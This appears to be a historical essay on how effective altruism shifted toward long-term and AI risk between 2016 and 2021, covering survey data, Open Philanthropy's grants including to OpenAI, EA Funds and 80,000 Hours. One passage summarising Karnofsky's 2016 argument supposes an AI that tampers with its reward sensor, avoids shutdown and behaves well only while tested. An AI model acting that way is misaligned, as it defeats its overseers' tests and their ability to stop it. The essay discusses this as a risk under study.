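# Effective altruism's shift toward the long-term future and AI risk, 2016 to 2021

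## What effective altruism was, and what changed between 2016 and 2021

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then do it. It took shape between about 2007 and 2012 in Oxford, in New York and on a few internet forums. Most outsiders came to know it for its advice to support the charities with the best evidence, ideally from controlled trials, that they save or improve many lives per dollar. In practice that meant malaria nets, deworming pills and cash grants for poor people in sub-Saharan Africa. Between 2016 and 2021 the movement's largest funder, its career advisers and its best-known philosophers gave growing priority to the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or wrecks its future, above all one caused by artificial intelligence. The apparent size of the shift depends a good deal on whether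 one counts money, people or opinions.

### The organisations and the ideas

*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) follows the usual account in tracing the movement to two organisations that began in 2007. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up GiveWell in New York to rank charities by the good they do per dollar. In Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. He launched it formally in 2009 with a fellow philosophy student, Will MacAskill. The pledge drew on the philosopher Peter Singer's long-standing argument that people in rich countries owe far more to the distant poor. In 2011 MacAskill and another student, Ben Todd, started 80,000 Hours, a careers advice service named after the number of hours in a working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism followed in 2012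 as an umbrella for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives away most of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began in 2011 as a project inside GiveWell for causes with less evidence behind them but larger possible benefits, and became a separate organisation in 2017.

80,000 Hours first became known for earning to give, which means taking a high-paying job, such as one in banking, in order to donate much of the income. Donors still have to choose between causes, and effective altruists usually compare these on importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing about it) and tractability (how far more work would help). Malaria nets do well on tractability, because trials have measured what a net achieves. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe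 through accident, misuse or loss of control. The case for working on it rests mainly on importance and neglectedness, and is weakest on tractability.

Effective altruists compare certain benefits with unlikely ones by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or, for the same money, lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With about 8 billion people alive, the reduction in risk is worth 800 lives in expectation, slightly less than the certain benefit. But if another 10 trillion people will live in the future provided humanity survives, counting them too makes the same reduction worth about a million lives, a thousand times the certain benefit. This conclusion assumes that future people count as much as people alive today, and that someone can tell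 that a project lowers the risk by one in ten million rather than not at all.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned that the far future goes well. MacAskill and others later defended strong longtermism, the bolder claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today.

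### Concern about AI before 2016

The argument from future people is older than the movement. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made it in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. An enormous number of people could live if humanity settled other star systems, and every century of delay forfeits some of those lives. But the future could last so long that a delay would forfeit only a tiny fraction of them, whereas extinction would forfeit them all. Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

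Several people who built EA knew this work firsthand. Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when the idea for Giving What We Can came up, and Bostrom helped design its first logo, as Gleiberman recounts. Nick Beckstead co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010, and then the Centre for Effective Altruism, while writing a doctoral thesis on existential risk, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, finished in 2013. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to arrive caring about poverty or animals and that the arguments about existential risk often won them over.

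EA also shared members with the rationalist community, a loose group of people who used forums such as LessWrong to discuss how to reason better. Many rationalists had absorbed the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about machines more intelligent than humans. In *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, which the volunteer team .impact put out that November, LessWrong was the most common place where respondents had first heard of EA. A fifth named it, compared with 11% who named a personal connection.

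### What members said they cared about

That questionnaire is part of the EA Survey series, which has run in most years since 2014, though not in 2016. The series is the best record of what ordinary members thought, but the organisers post links where effective altruists gather and count whoever replies, so the percentages may not represent the whole movement.

The causes that effective altruists ranked first show little sign of the shift. In 2015, 37% of the 2,352 respondents who considered themselves effective altruists gave poverty as their top priority, and the runner-up, research into which causes to prioritise, had 9.4%. *EA Survey 2017 Series* (McCormick, 2017) reported that 601 people, nearly 41%, chose poverty and 237, about 16%, chose AI. Poverty remained the most popular single cause in 2018 and 2019, and in 2020 it had the highest average rating.

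In 2014 and 2015, about 16% of respondents thought the movement should spend nothing on AI. McCormick found that by 2017 only about 6% did. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* compared causes' average ratings since 2015 on a five-point scale from "no resources" to "top priority". Poverty's rating had fallen steadily, while AI's had risen until it tied with cause prioritisation for second place.

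The results also depend on how causes are grouped. The survey lists poverty as a single option but divides the long-term future into AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, which splits the vote. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, in which 2,455 people rated at least one cause, combining those options narrowed poverty's lead but did not close it. The same was true in 2019. That year, however, the organisers also made people choose one broad area, and Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports that 40.8% chose the long-term future, more than chose any other area. This was partly because the broad category drew in people whose main concern was a different specific cause. Among those who had put climate change first, 46% chose the long-term future. The 40.8% is therefore a poor guide to how many people cared most about AI.

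Some effective altruists changed their minds about which cause to prioritise. Of the 1,944 people who answered a question about this in 2019, 42% said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had started with. Of those who had switched, 57% had moved away from poverty, and a little over half now favoured the long-term future. But the long-run averages come from a different set of respondents each year, and Rethink Priorities warn that the shift in them may reflect supporters of near-term causes dropping out and longtermists joining, rather than people changing their minds.

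### Where the money and the people went

Spending shifted less than opinion did. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates that effective altruists gave roughly $416 million in 2019, including $185 million (44%) to global health and $40 million (10%) to AI. The estimate uses Open Philanthropy's average annual grants over 2017 to 2019, because single grants are large and often cover three years or more. It then adds donations from GiveWell's other donors and some guesses about everyone else. The total excludes donors who do not identify their giving as EA, such as the Gates Foundation.

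The author also estimated what the most engaged members were working on, using responses from people in the 2019 survey who rated their own engagement five out of five. To combine money with labour, they valued a year of work at $100,000, a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten. The last column gives the ideal split according to people at a 2020 meeting of EA leaders, where staff of longtermist organisations were heavily represented.

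| Cause | Money, 2019 | Work of the most engaged | Money and work combined | Leaders' ideal, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | 44% | 6% | 30% | 9% |
| AI | 10% | 18% | 13% | 28% |
| Animal welfare | 13% | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Movement building, cause research, rationality | 6% | 37% | 17% | 23% |

Three times as many of the most engaged people worked on AI as on global poverty, while global health received more than four times as much money as AI. One reason for the gap, according to 80,000 Hours, is that global health already had charities that could spend large sums well, and GiveWell brought in donors who would not have funded anything else, whereas the newer fields were still training people and working out what to support. If that is right, AI's small share of the budget partly reflects a shortage of things to fund, and is weaker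 evidence of how highly funders rated the cause.

The 44% for global health is inflated by GiveWell's own donors. Without the roughly $105 million that the author added for global health donors outside Open Philanthropy, about $80 million remains, a little under a third of the foundation's roughly $260 million a year. Global health was still the foundation's largest cause, and AI could have received at most about 15%.

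Open Philanthropy made its first longtermist grant in 2015, according to *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a tally of public grant records. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (NunoSempere, 2022) shows that global health received the most money from the foundation in most years. Catastrophic risks usually came second from 2017 onwards, and AI was usually the largest item among them. A trend line fitted to the yearly totals in *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* rises by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021, after inflation, but accounts for less than half of the variation in those totals. In 2020 the foundation recommended over $200 million in grants. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that most of this went to GiveWell's top charities and six other areas, including AI and criminal justice reform.

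All these totals depend on who counts as an EA funder. One reader, commenting on a later update of the tally, *Historical EA funding data* (2025), objected that foundations outside the count may well supply most of the money for the charities effective altruists favour. Many of those charities work in global health, so a wider count would probably make AI's share even smaller.

### Was there a turn?

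Some people who followed the movement through these years remember the leaders shifting first and the members later. The surveys lend this some support. In 2020, respondents who said they were more engaged in EA rated longtermist causes higher and near-term causes lower. Rethink Charity estimated that in 2019, people who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours, which has put AI and other existential risks at the top of its problem list since 2016, were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to choose the long-term future. But members of LessWrong, which was never under the EA leadership's control, were about 20 points more likely to do so. All the factors in that statistical model together accounted for only about 15% of the variation in people's choices. The coaching result could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to ask for coaching.

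Others dislike the word "turn" because they think EA had both aims all along and that its work on the far future grew without crowding out its work on poverty. They are largely right about spending, since the money GiveWell raised to help the global poor grew from $293 million in 2020 to $595 million in 2021. But their view fits the opinion data badly. Two in five respondents had changed cause, and outright opposition to AI work had more than halved in two or three years.

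Gleiberman, a doctoral researcher at the University of Antwerp, is much more critical. She spent four years reading the movement's forums and archived web pages, drawing on 4,836 documents but interviewing no one. She concludes that, from the start, EA talked to the public about poverty and to its committed members about AI and existential risk. In her account, the public message gave the movement credibility and brought in recruits, some of whom then moved on to AI and existential risk. She does not accuse anyone of insincerity, and grants that the longtermists believe they have found the best way to help.

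Gleiberman has strong evidence about the founders' interests, and the surveys' gap between more and less engaged members is what we would expect if she were right. We would also expect people to have switched from global poverty to the long-term future, as they did, although honest persuasion would have had the same effect. The spending is harder for her to explain. A movement that needed global health mainly to attract people would not have had to spend $185 million a year on it, more than four times what it spent on AI. Gleiberman can reply that donors and casual members are not the core, because she defines EA as what its founders and leaders say it is. Under that definition, poverty's lead in the surveys cannot count against her thesis, but the thesis then covers only a few dozen influential people and leaves open what the thousands of others were doing.

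She also dates a change to about 2016 or 2017, when the leaders began to endorse work on AI and existential risk more openly. Members complained that the central organisations were dictating priorities, and many of those who objected seem to have drifted away after 2018. Their departure could have moved the survey averages without anyone changing their mind.

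## Why Open Philanthropy took up AI risk and funded OpenAI

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, largely because Karnofsky, who ran it, had changed his mind. Four years earlier he had published a long critique of the best-known organisation working on the problem. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he called his move from sceptic to advocate "a major factor" in the foundation's decision. He and his colleagues had deliberately given a few individuals this much say over what they funded.

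### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people who later became effective altruists. They told him about Yudkowsky and the nonprofit now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on value alignment, the problem of ensuring that a very capable AI system's goals match human ones. They also showed him Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. In a personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalls that he enjoyed these ideas but thought the arguments too simple and abstract to act on. When he tried such arguments on friends, they tended to find them crazy in a way that was hard to refute.

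Karnofsky's 2012 critique made two main objections. The first was that MIRI expected advanced AI to be an agent, which acts on its own to achieve a goal. Karnofsky thought it could just as well be a tool, which works out an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. The second was that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments. He assumed that a topic this important had to have experts somewhere, and that if they were ignoring MIRI they probably had a good reason, perhaps the difference between tools and agents. Many of MIRI's supporters told him the stakes were so high that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity, but both he and MIRI rejected that argument.

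Karnofsky began to doubt his assumption about experts after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no interest in AI risk or were afraid of looking unserious, and that few had concrete reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book that argued for taking the risk seriously. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read seemed weak to him, and no researcher used anything like his distinction between tools and agents.

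A conference that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the matter for him. Reports from the conference persuaded him that the experts had no strong counterargument, though he thought the open letter that followed was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of Bostrom. He concluded that there were no experts on AI risk in the sense he had assumed, because no branch of computer science covered the subject and nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

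This was a good reason to stop treating the experts' silence as disagreement, but it is much weaker evidence that the danger is real, since researchers who have never considered an argument cannot tell us whether it is right. Some of his other reasons bear more directly on the danger. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, was attracting a lot of excitement, and it seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. He had also expected that people would be able to see how AI systems reached their answers, but researchers found this very hard with the new systems.

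Meanwhile Karnofsky was coming to think better of effective altruists. He decided that they had been right about AI early, so he trusted them more, which made him readier to accept what they said about AI. He also shared a house with Beckstead, though he considered his social circle a relatively minor influence. The movement's thinkers had therefore persuaded its largest funder before the funder's money began to reshape the movement.

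### The case he made in May 2016

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI would not have to resemble a human mind. Systems that could do most of the full-time jobs that existed worldwide in 2016, at about the cost of human workers, would probably qualify. He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was moderately confident in that estimate, and highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

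The survey of AI researchers that Karnofsky found most useful gave a similar figure, but he suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the kinds of reasoning that AI systems still could not do. The list did not seem especially long, and further progress in deep learning might remove many of its items. Karnofsky disclosed that all three were fairly junior researchers and close friends of his, and admitted that outside readers had no practical way to check the most important part of his argument.

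He did not think this was the kind of argument he had rejected in 2012. Nobody can assess an infinitesimal probability, but he felt able to tell 10% from 5%. For instance, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

In a companion post published the same day, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged the cause by the foundation's three criteria. Under importance, he distinguished misuse from accidents. Terrorists or an authoritarian government might misuse AI, or some technology that AI made possible, and do nearly limitless damage. An accident could happen if a capable system pursued a goal that its programmers had specified badly. For example, a system trained to maximise a reward signal might learn that the surest way to do so is to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then avoid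 being shut down. It could behave well in every test and try this only once it had enough access to the real world. Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely, partly because people would work to prevent it, but likely enough to matter given the stakes. He gave less priority to job losses, which he expected to come gradually and to receive more attention from others.

The cause was also neglected. Only a few organisations worked on AI risk, most of them had ties to EA, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning. The largest private donor was Elon Musk, who had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants, a programme Open Philanthropy co-funded in 2015. By 2016 Musk was concentrating on OpenAI, a new nonprofit laboratory. Karnofsky had worried that the attention to AI risk since *Superintelligence* would bring in other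 funders, but he still saw large gaps.

Tractability had always been Karnofsky's biggest doubt. He worried that transformative AI might be more than a century away, and that research done in 2016 might have nothing to do with the systems eventually built. Against this, he argued that the research would be more relevant if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that he had since learned of technical problems worth working on in any case. He added that even if the projects failed, they would train people who could help later. That last argument applies to almost any distant problem, so it gives little reason to choose AI in particular. Karnofsky called the cause's tractability only "reasonable", but thought that was enough given how well the cause did on the other two criteria.

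Before publishing, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers it did not know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. Most seemed broadly supportive, though few had spent much time on the question. The conversations made Karnofsky slightly more confident. They probably overstated researchers' support, because a few prominent researchers whom he expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk, and those who did talk had little reason to antagonise a potential funder.

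Karnofsky listed many reservations. Catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent, or the big AI laboratories might do all the necessary work without him. Publicity about the risk could alarm people and lead to bad regulation. He also feared that he was in an "echo chamber", in which his closest advisers and other effective altruists kept confirming what he already thought. This fear was reasonable, because his forecast depended on three friends he had met through GiveWell and EA.

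Karnofsky considered AI urgent because it might arrive soon. If the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible, he would still have funded the cause, but with lower priority. He did not rest the case on the value of the far future. He had discussed that idea in *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014), and philosophers in the movement later built strong longtermism on it. But his 2016 argument includes no estimate of how many people might live in the future, even in its notes, and in one note he says that a few other causes are of comparable importance. He came closest to a longtermist argument when he remarked that misuse of AI could have permanent effects.

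He did consider future generations. At a GiveWell research event in New York in May 2017, he told donors that even a small contribution to averting a catastrophe could affect all the generations that follow. But on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, he said that he distrusted most plans for improving the very long run and made an exception for AI partly because it looked likely to come soon. Someone who rejects longtermism could therefore accept most of the reasoning that first led Open Philanthropy to AI.

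### Betting on long shots

Karnofsky could act on such uncertain reasoning because Open Philanthropy had already adopted what it called hits-based giving. The idea comes from venture capital, where one enormous success can pay for many failures. In April 2016 Open Philanthropy illustrated it with two imaginary $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The two have the same expected value. Open Philanthropy also gave real examples, including the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution and, by some estimates, saved over a billion people from starvation.

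A funder who works this way does not wait for strong evidence or for experts to agree, because by then others are usually funding the work. Open Philanthropy also decided not to try too hard to avoid conflicts of interest and echo chambers. It reasoned that if a few projects account for most of the good a foundation does, ruling out ideas from friends who share its values could mean missing one of them. It promised to look for counterarguments and to tell its own decision-makers about personal connections. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the best and worst grants may look alike from outside, and expected many people to see its choices as speculation from inside a bubble.

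In May 2016 Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy was making a bigger bet on AI than on any other cause that year, more in senior staff time than in money. The foundation had plenty of money but few experienced people, and few good AI projects were ready to fund. He hoped that if his senior colleagues spent a year getting to know the field, they would find or create better ones.

Open Philanthropy's first grants for work on AI risk were modest, totalling about $7.5 million by October 2016, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of this, $5.5 million went to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell leads at Berkeley. MIRI received $500,000 that year, even though Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about its research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over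 three years, mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of one piece of MIRI's work. After weighing all its technical advisers' views, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's approach, but it now thought there was a real chance that the research would prove extremely valuable.

Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, explained the broader plan in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). Open Philanthropy wanted a community of specialists in place before transformative AI arrived, so it funded professors and their students at Berkeley and Montreal to work on making AI systems do what their operators intend. It also planned fellowships for doctoral students. Dewey was much less sure how to find people who could advise governments and companies, because no academic field taught the right mix of skills.

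### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, to be paid over three years. This was four times the total it had given to work on AI risk by the previous October. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what OpenAI would do with the money.

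OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. Open Philanthropy wanted close involvement with an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, because it expected such organisations to shape how people did safety research and how seriously others took it. Only OpenAI and Google's DeepMind clearly fitted this description. Karnofsky told the donors in New York that the best jobs in AI were moving from universities to companies and that Open Philanthropy could not really fund Google's laboratories. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and he hoped to help make safety as interesting and prestigious there as the rest of AI research.

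Open Philanthropy knew that the size of the grant would surprise people. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than a group that worked only on reducing risk. A close relationship with OpenAI would also be useful in many situations, whereas a particular line of research might not matter. And because OpenAI had other large donors, Open Philanthropy would not be supplying too much of OpenAI's budget.

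When OpenAI launched, it stressed the importance of distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement, though it expected some in future. It planned to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly at the end. In these reviews it would assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how far OpenAI's leaders and Open Philanthropy agreed about AI risk.

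At the end of the write-up, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Amodei had helped shape the forecast that made AI a priority, and now worked for the organisation that received the largest grant. Readers could not tell how much these ties had affected the decision. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with.

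### Did the grant speed up AI?

Critics object that Open Philanthropy helped a laboratory that went on to speed up AI, which left less time to make it safe. The $30 million may not have made much difference, since OpenAI later raised billions from other sources. The endorsement may have mattered more, because it signaled to people worried about AI risk that OpenAI was a good place to work, and some of those who went there helped make its systems more powerful. Even some effective altruists who defend the grant regard this effect as its main possible harm.

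Open Philanthropy did not mention this danger when it announced the grant, perhaps because of Karnofsky's views. In 2016 he opposed early regulation partly because it might slow AI down, and he thought existing systems did a lot of good and posed few risks.

On the podcast in 2023, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare, but he did not accept that OpenAI had done more harm than good. He thought it had set some important precedents and probably cared more about AI risk than whatever company would have taken its place. He also said people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI as a whole, since much of the point was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

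His last point is the strongest, because a small grant could have been worthwhile if it made an influential laboratory noticeably more careful. Whether it did depends largely on what Karnofsky achieved on the board, and very little about that is public. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published answers to the questions it set itself in 2017. According to *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic account of the field, close relationships with major donors help explain how people concerned about AI risk gained influence in leading companies in the 2010s. That fits Karnofsky's hopes for the partnership, but it does not show what OpenAI would have done without him.

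Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that September. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Karnofsky had been off the board for two years by then, though some people trace the dismissal back to the 2017 grant.

Also in 2021, Dario and Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a rival company that presented itself as more focused on safety. The founders included two of the three advisers behind the 2016 forecast, Dario Amodei and Olah. Daniela Amodei, by then married to Karnofsky, became Anthropic's president. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and later joined Anthropic. Whether Anthropic's founding counts for or against the grant depends on whether another leading laboratory made AI safer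 or sped up the race.

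## Small donors, career advice and Bankman-Fried's fortune

Open Philanthropy's staff soon managed other people's donations as well. At the end of February 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism launched EA Funds, which let donors pay into a shared pool for one cause and have an expert choose the charities. The four pools covered global health and development, animal welfare, the far future (this pool was soon renamed the Long-Term Future Fund) and building the EA community. In *EA Funds beta launch*, Vaughan (2017) described all the managers as Open Philanthropy staff, though Hassenfeld, who managed the global health pool, ran GiveWell. Beckstead, by then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, managed both the far-future and community pools.

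### The last-dollar argument

Some readers asked why they should give money to employees of a foundation that already had billions. Vaughan replied that a donation should do at least as much good per dollar as Open Philanthropy's "last dollar", the least valuable dollar it would give away before its money ran out. Suppose a donor puts $1,000 into a fund and the manager finds nothing better than the charities Open Philanthropy already supports. The manager can give the $1,000 to one of those charities, and Open Philanthropy can then cut its own grant by $1,000 and keep the money for later, which in effect adds the donor's $1,000 to its budget.

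How much this should reassure donors depends on how much good Open Philanthropy's last dollar would do. Open Philanthropy guessed that it would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities, but called the guess very tentative and unstable. Within two months, the organisers also admitted that they had left out a serious risk. Open Philanthropy might not spend its last dollar for decades, and a donor would have to trust it for all that time.

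To beat this minimum, a manager had to find things Open Philanthropy could not fund. Vaughan suggested projects that were too small, too urgent or too risky for the foundation's reputation, and charities that already got as much of their budget from Open Philanthropy as it would provide. Vaughan conceded that the arrangement gave a few like-minded people control of more money, and hoped to reduce Open Philanthropy staff to half of the managers or fewer after a three-month trial. Its staff were attractive as managers because they already studied these fields, so they would waste little time if the funds raised little.

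By April 2017 donors had given $311,562 to the global health fund and $118,342 to the long-term fund. Regular monthly donations were much closer, at $10,529 for the global health fund and $8,151 for the long-term fund.

### Idle money

The Long-Term Future Fund made its first grant that March. Andrew Critch had asked for $50,000 to start the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which would give researchers administrative and technical help. Beckstead wrote in the fund's *March 2017* (2017) report that he gave $14,838, all the fund had, and that the rest came from elsewhere. He knew Critch and did little to check whether someone else would have paid.

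The fund made no other grant for well over a year. In January 2018 Henry Stanley, a donor to EA Funds, pointed out in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently* that the fund had $348,167 unspent, nearly everything it had ever received. He repeated the figure in April, though it was out of date by then. In July another member complained that the fund had held over $1 million in April, but also quoted $348,167 for the same month.

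The larger figure is more accurate. That August, Beckstead announced grants that used up the money at his disposal, including four from the long-term fund that totaled $917,002 (Beckstead, *July 2018*, 2018). Donations of cryptocurrency had increased the balance. Bookkeeping may explain some of the remaining difference. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds* (2018), the balances it gave in March included promised donations that had not arrived, and some of those promises came from people trying out the website.

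Beckstead answered the complaints by saying that Open Philanthropy could fund most of the grants he wanted to make, and that he focused on his work there because it had far more to give. He had no time to vet small new projects, and feared that badly chosen ones would represent important ideas poorly or keep better projects from starting. In his final grants from the long-term fund, more than half the money went to MIRI and the rest to 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning. Several members objected that donors could have thought of these organisations themselves.

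The Centre for Effective Altruism accepted that it had been too optimistic about how easily the managers would find good projects that their employers would not fund. Vaughan's reason for choosing Open Philanthropy staff had turned out to be a drawback, because these staff already had a much bigger budget for the same field and the fund was seldom worth their time. For its first year and a half, the fund mostly let donors follow Open Philanthropy after a delay, and it can't have added much to a shift that the foundation had already begun.

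### The committee's grants

Beckstead stepped down, staying on as an adviser, and a committee took over in October 2018. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* named Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur who spent part of his time at MIRI, as chair. The other members were Toner, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu and Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong. They planned to make grants three times a year. Their first round granted about $95,500, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) report, but it was hurried and left many promising applications unassessed.

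The next round of grants was much larger and set off the fund's best-known dispute. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report lists 21 grants worth $875,150. Three established organisations, CFAR, MIRI and Ought, received $250,000 between them. The rest went to individuals or to small projects they ran, the kind of applicant Beckstead had said he could not vet. These grants included $39,000 for Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment and $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to study machine learning before starting a doctorate.

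The fiercest argument was over a $28,000 recommendation that the fund never paid for. The committee wanted to give printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction by Yudkowsky, to winners of international mathematics competitions, but a private donor paid before the Centre for Effective Altruism had decided. In the forum discussion started by the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), others doubted the value of paying people to study or do independent research without a specific project. One commenter counted four recommendations, totalling $138,000, that several people had questioned. Defenders praised the length and candour of Habryka's explanations, and warned that harsh comments would make it harder to find anyone willing to do the job.

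Critics had a better case about personal ties. Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, one of whom had co-founded a software company with him, each time citing how much he had learned about AI safety from talking to them. Habryka recommended $150,000 for CFAR while he was technically its employee, which he disclosed. He also explained that he had turned down some promising plans because he could not judge the applicant without much more work. He had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote about, but he relied heavily on referrals from people he trusted and on applicants' public writing. That may be a sensible way to give away $30,000 at a time, since thorough checks would cancel out much of the benefit. It also tended to keep the money within the existing network of people worried about AI.

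The same commenter estimated that 73% of the money the committee had recommended would go to projects that neither individual donors nor Open Philanthropy would have found. That figure is probably too high, because the commenter counted every recipient except the three established organisations. Even so, the fund was finally doing something Open Philanthropy was not.

The fund also relied on large donors. Applications for the April 2019 round had already closed when an unexpected gift of about $715,000 arrived, and the committee reopened them for another two weeks. In 2021 the fund received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*).

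By then the fund had a new chair, Asya Bergal, and was growing quickly. It spent $1.4 million in 2020, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report covers 27 grants worth $1.65 million since November 2020. The largest, $250,000, paid for Amon Elders to do a doctorate in computer science focused on AI safety. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, estimated that giving a doctoral student another $20,000 a year would buy two to eight extra hours of productive work a week, at roughly $50 to $200 an hour. He was very keen to pay $50 an hour for a typical junior safety researcher's time, but leaned against paying $200.

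Even so, most of the money that passed through EA Funds went to causes other than the long-term future. By February 2021 its four funds had given out about $27.6 million, including $13.4 million for global health, nearly half the total, and $4.2 million from the long-term fund, or 15%. Donors who could choose between causes on the same website had therefore not followed Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours very far toward long-term causes.

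The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, having made over 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. That total was only slightly more than Open Philanthropy's single grant to OpenAI, but it funded hundreds of people and small groups, some of whom got their first money from it. The fund's outgoing head explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many other funders now supported AI safety and that the managers had other work they preferred. Some of the grants he liked best had also created legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism. A new Transformative AI Fund, with full-time staff, replaced it and received about $0.9 million of its remaining money. The new fund will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI, whereas the old one could fund anything that might improve the long-term future.

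### How 80,000 Hours came to rank AI first

Many of the fund's grantees were changing careers or trying to, which 80,000 Hours had encouraged people to do for years. It put AI at the top of its list of problems in 2016, the year Open Philanthropy made AI a priority. In March 2017 Robert Wiblin, its research director, set out the case in a longer problem profile. He put the chance of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence within a century at 1% to 10%, and estimated that the world would spend only about $9 million that year on preventing one.

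80,000 Hours scored each problem on scale (importance), neglectedness and solvability (tractability). Two extra points meant ten times as much, so adding the scores was equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. AI got 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability, which meant that doubling the work on the problem might solve about 1% of it. AI could still come first because its other two scores were so high. Its scale score was high largely because extinction would also deprive future generations of their lives. A reader who gave those generations little weight would have to take several points off that score, which could easily move AI below global health or factory farming. The scores were rough judgements, but they made the staff's assumptions easy to see.

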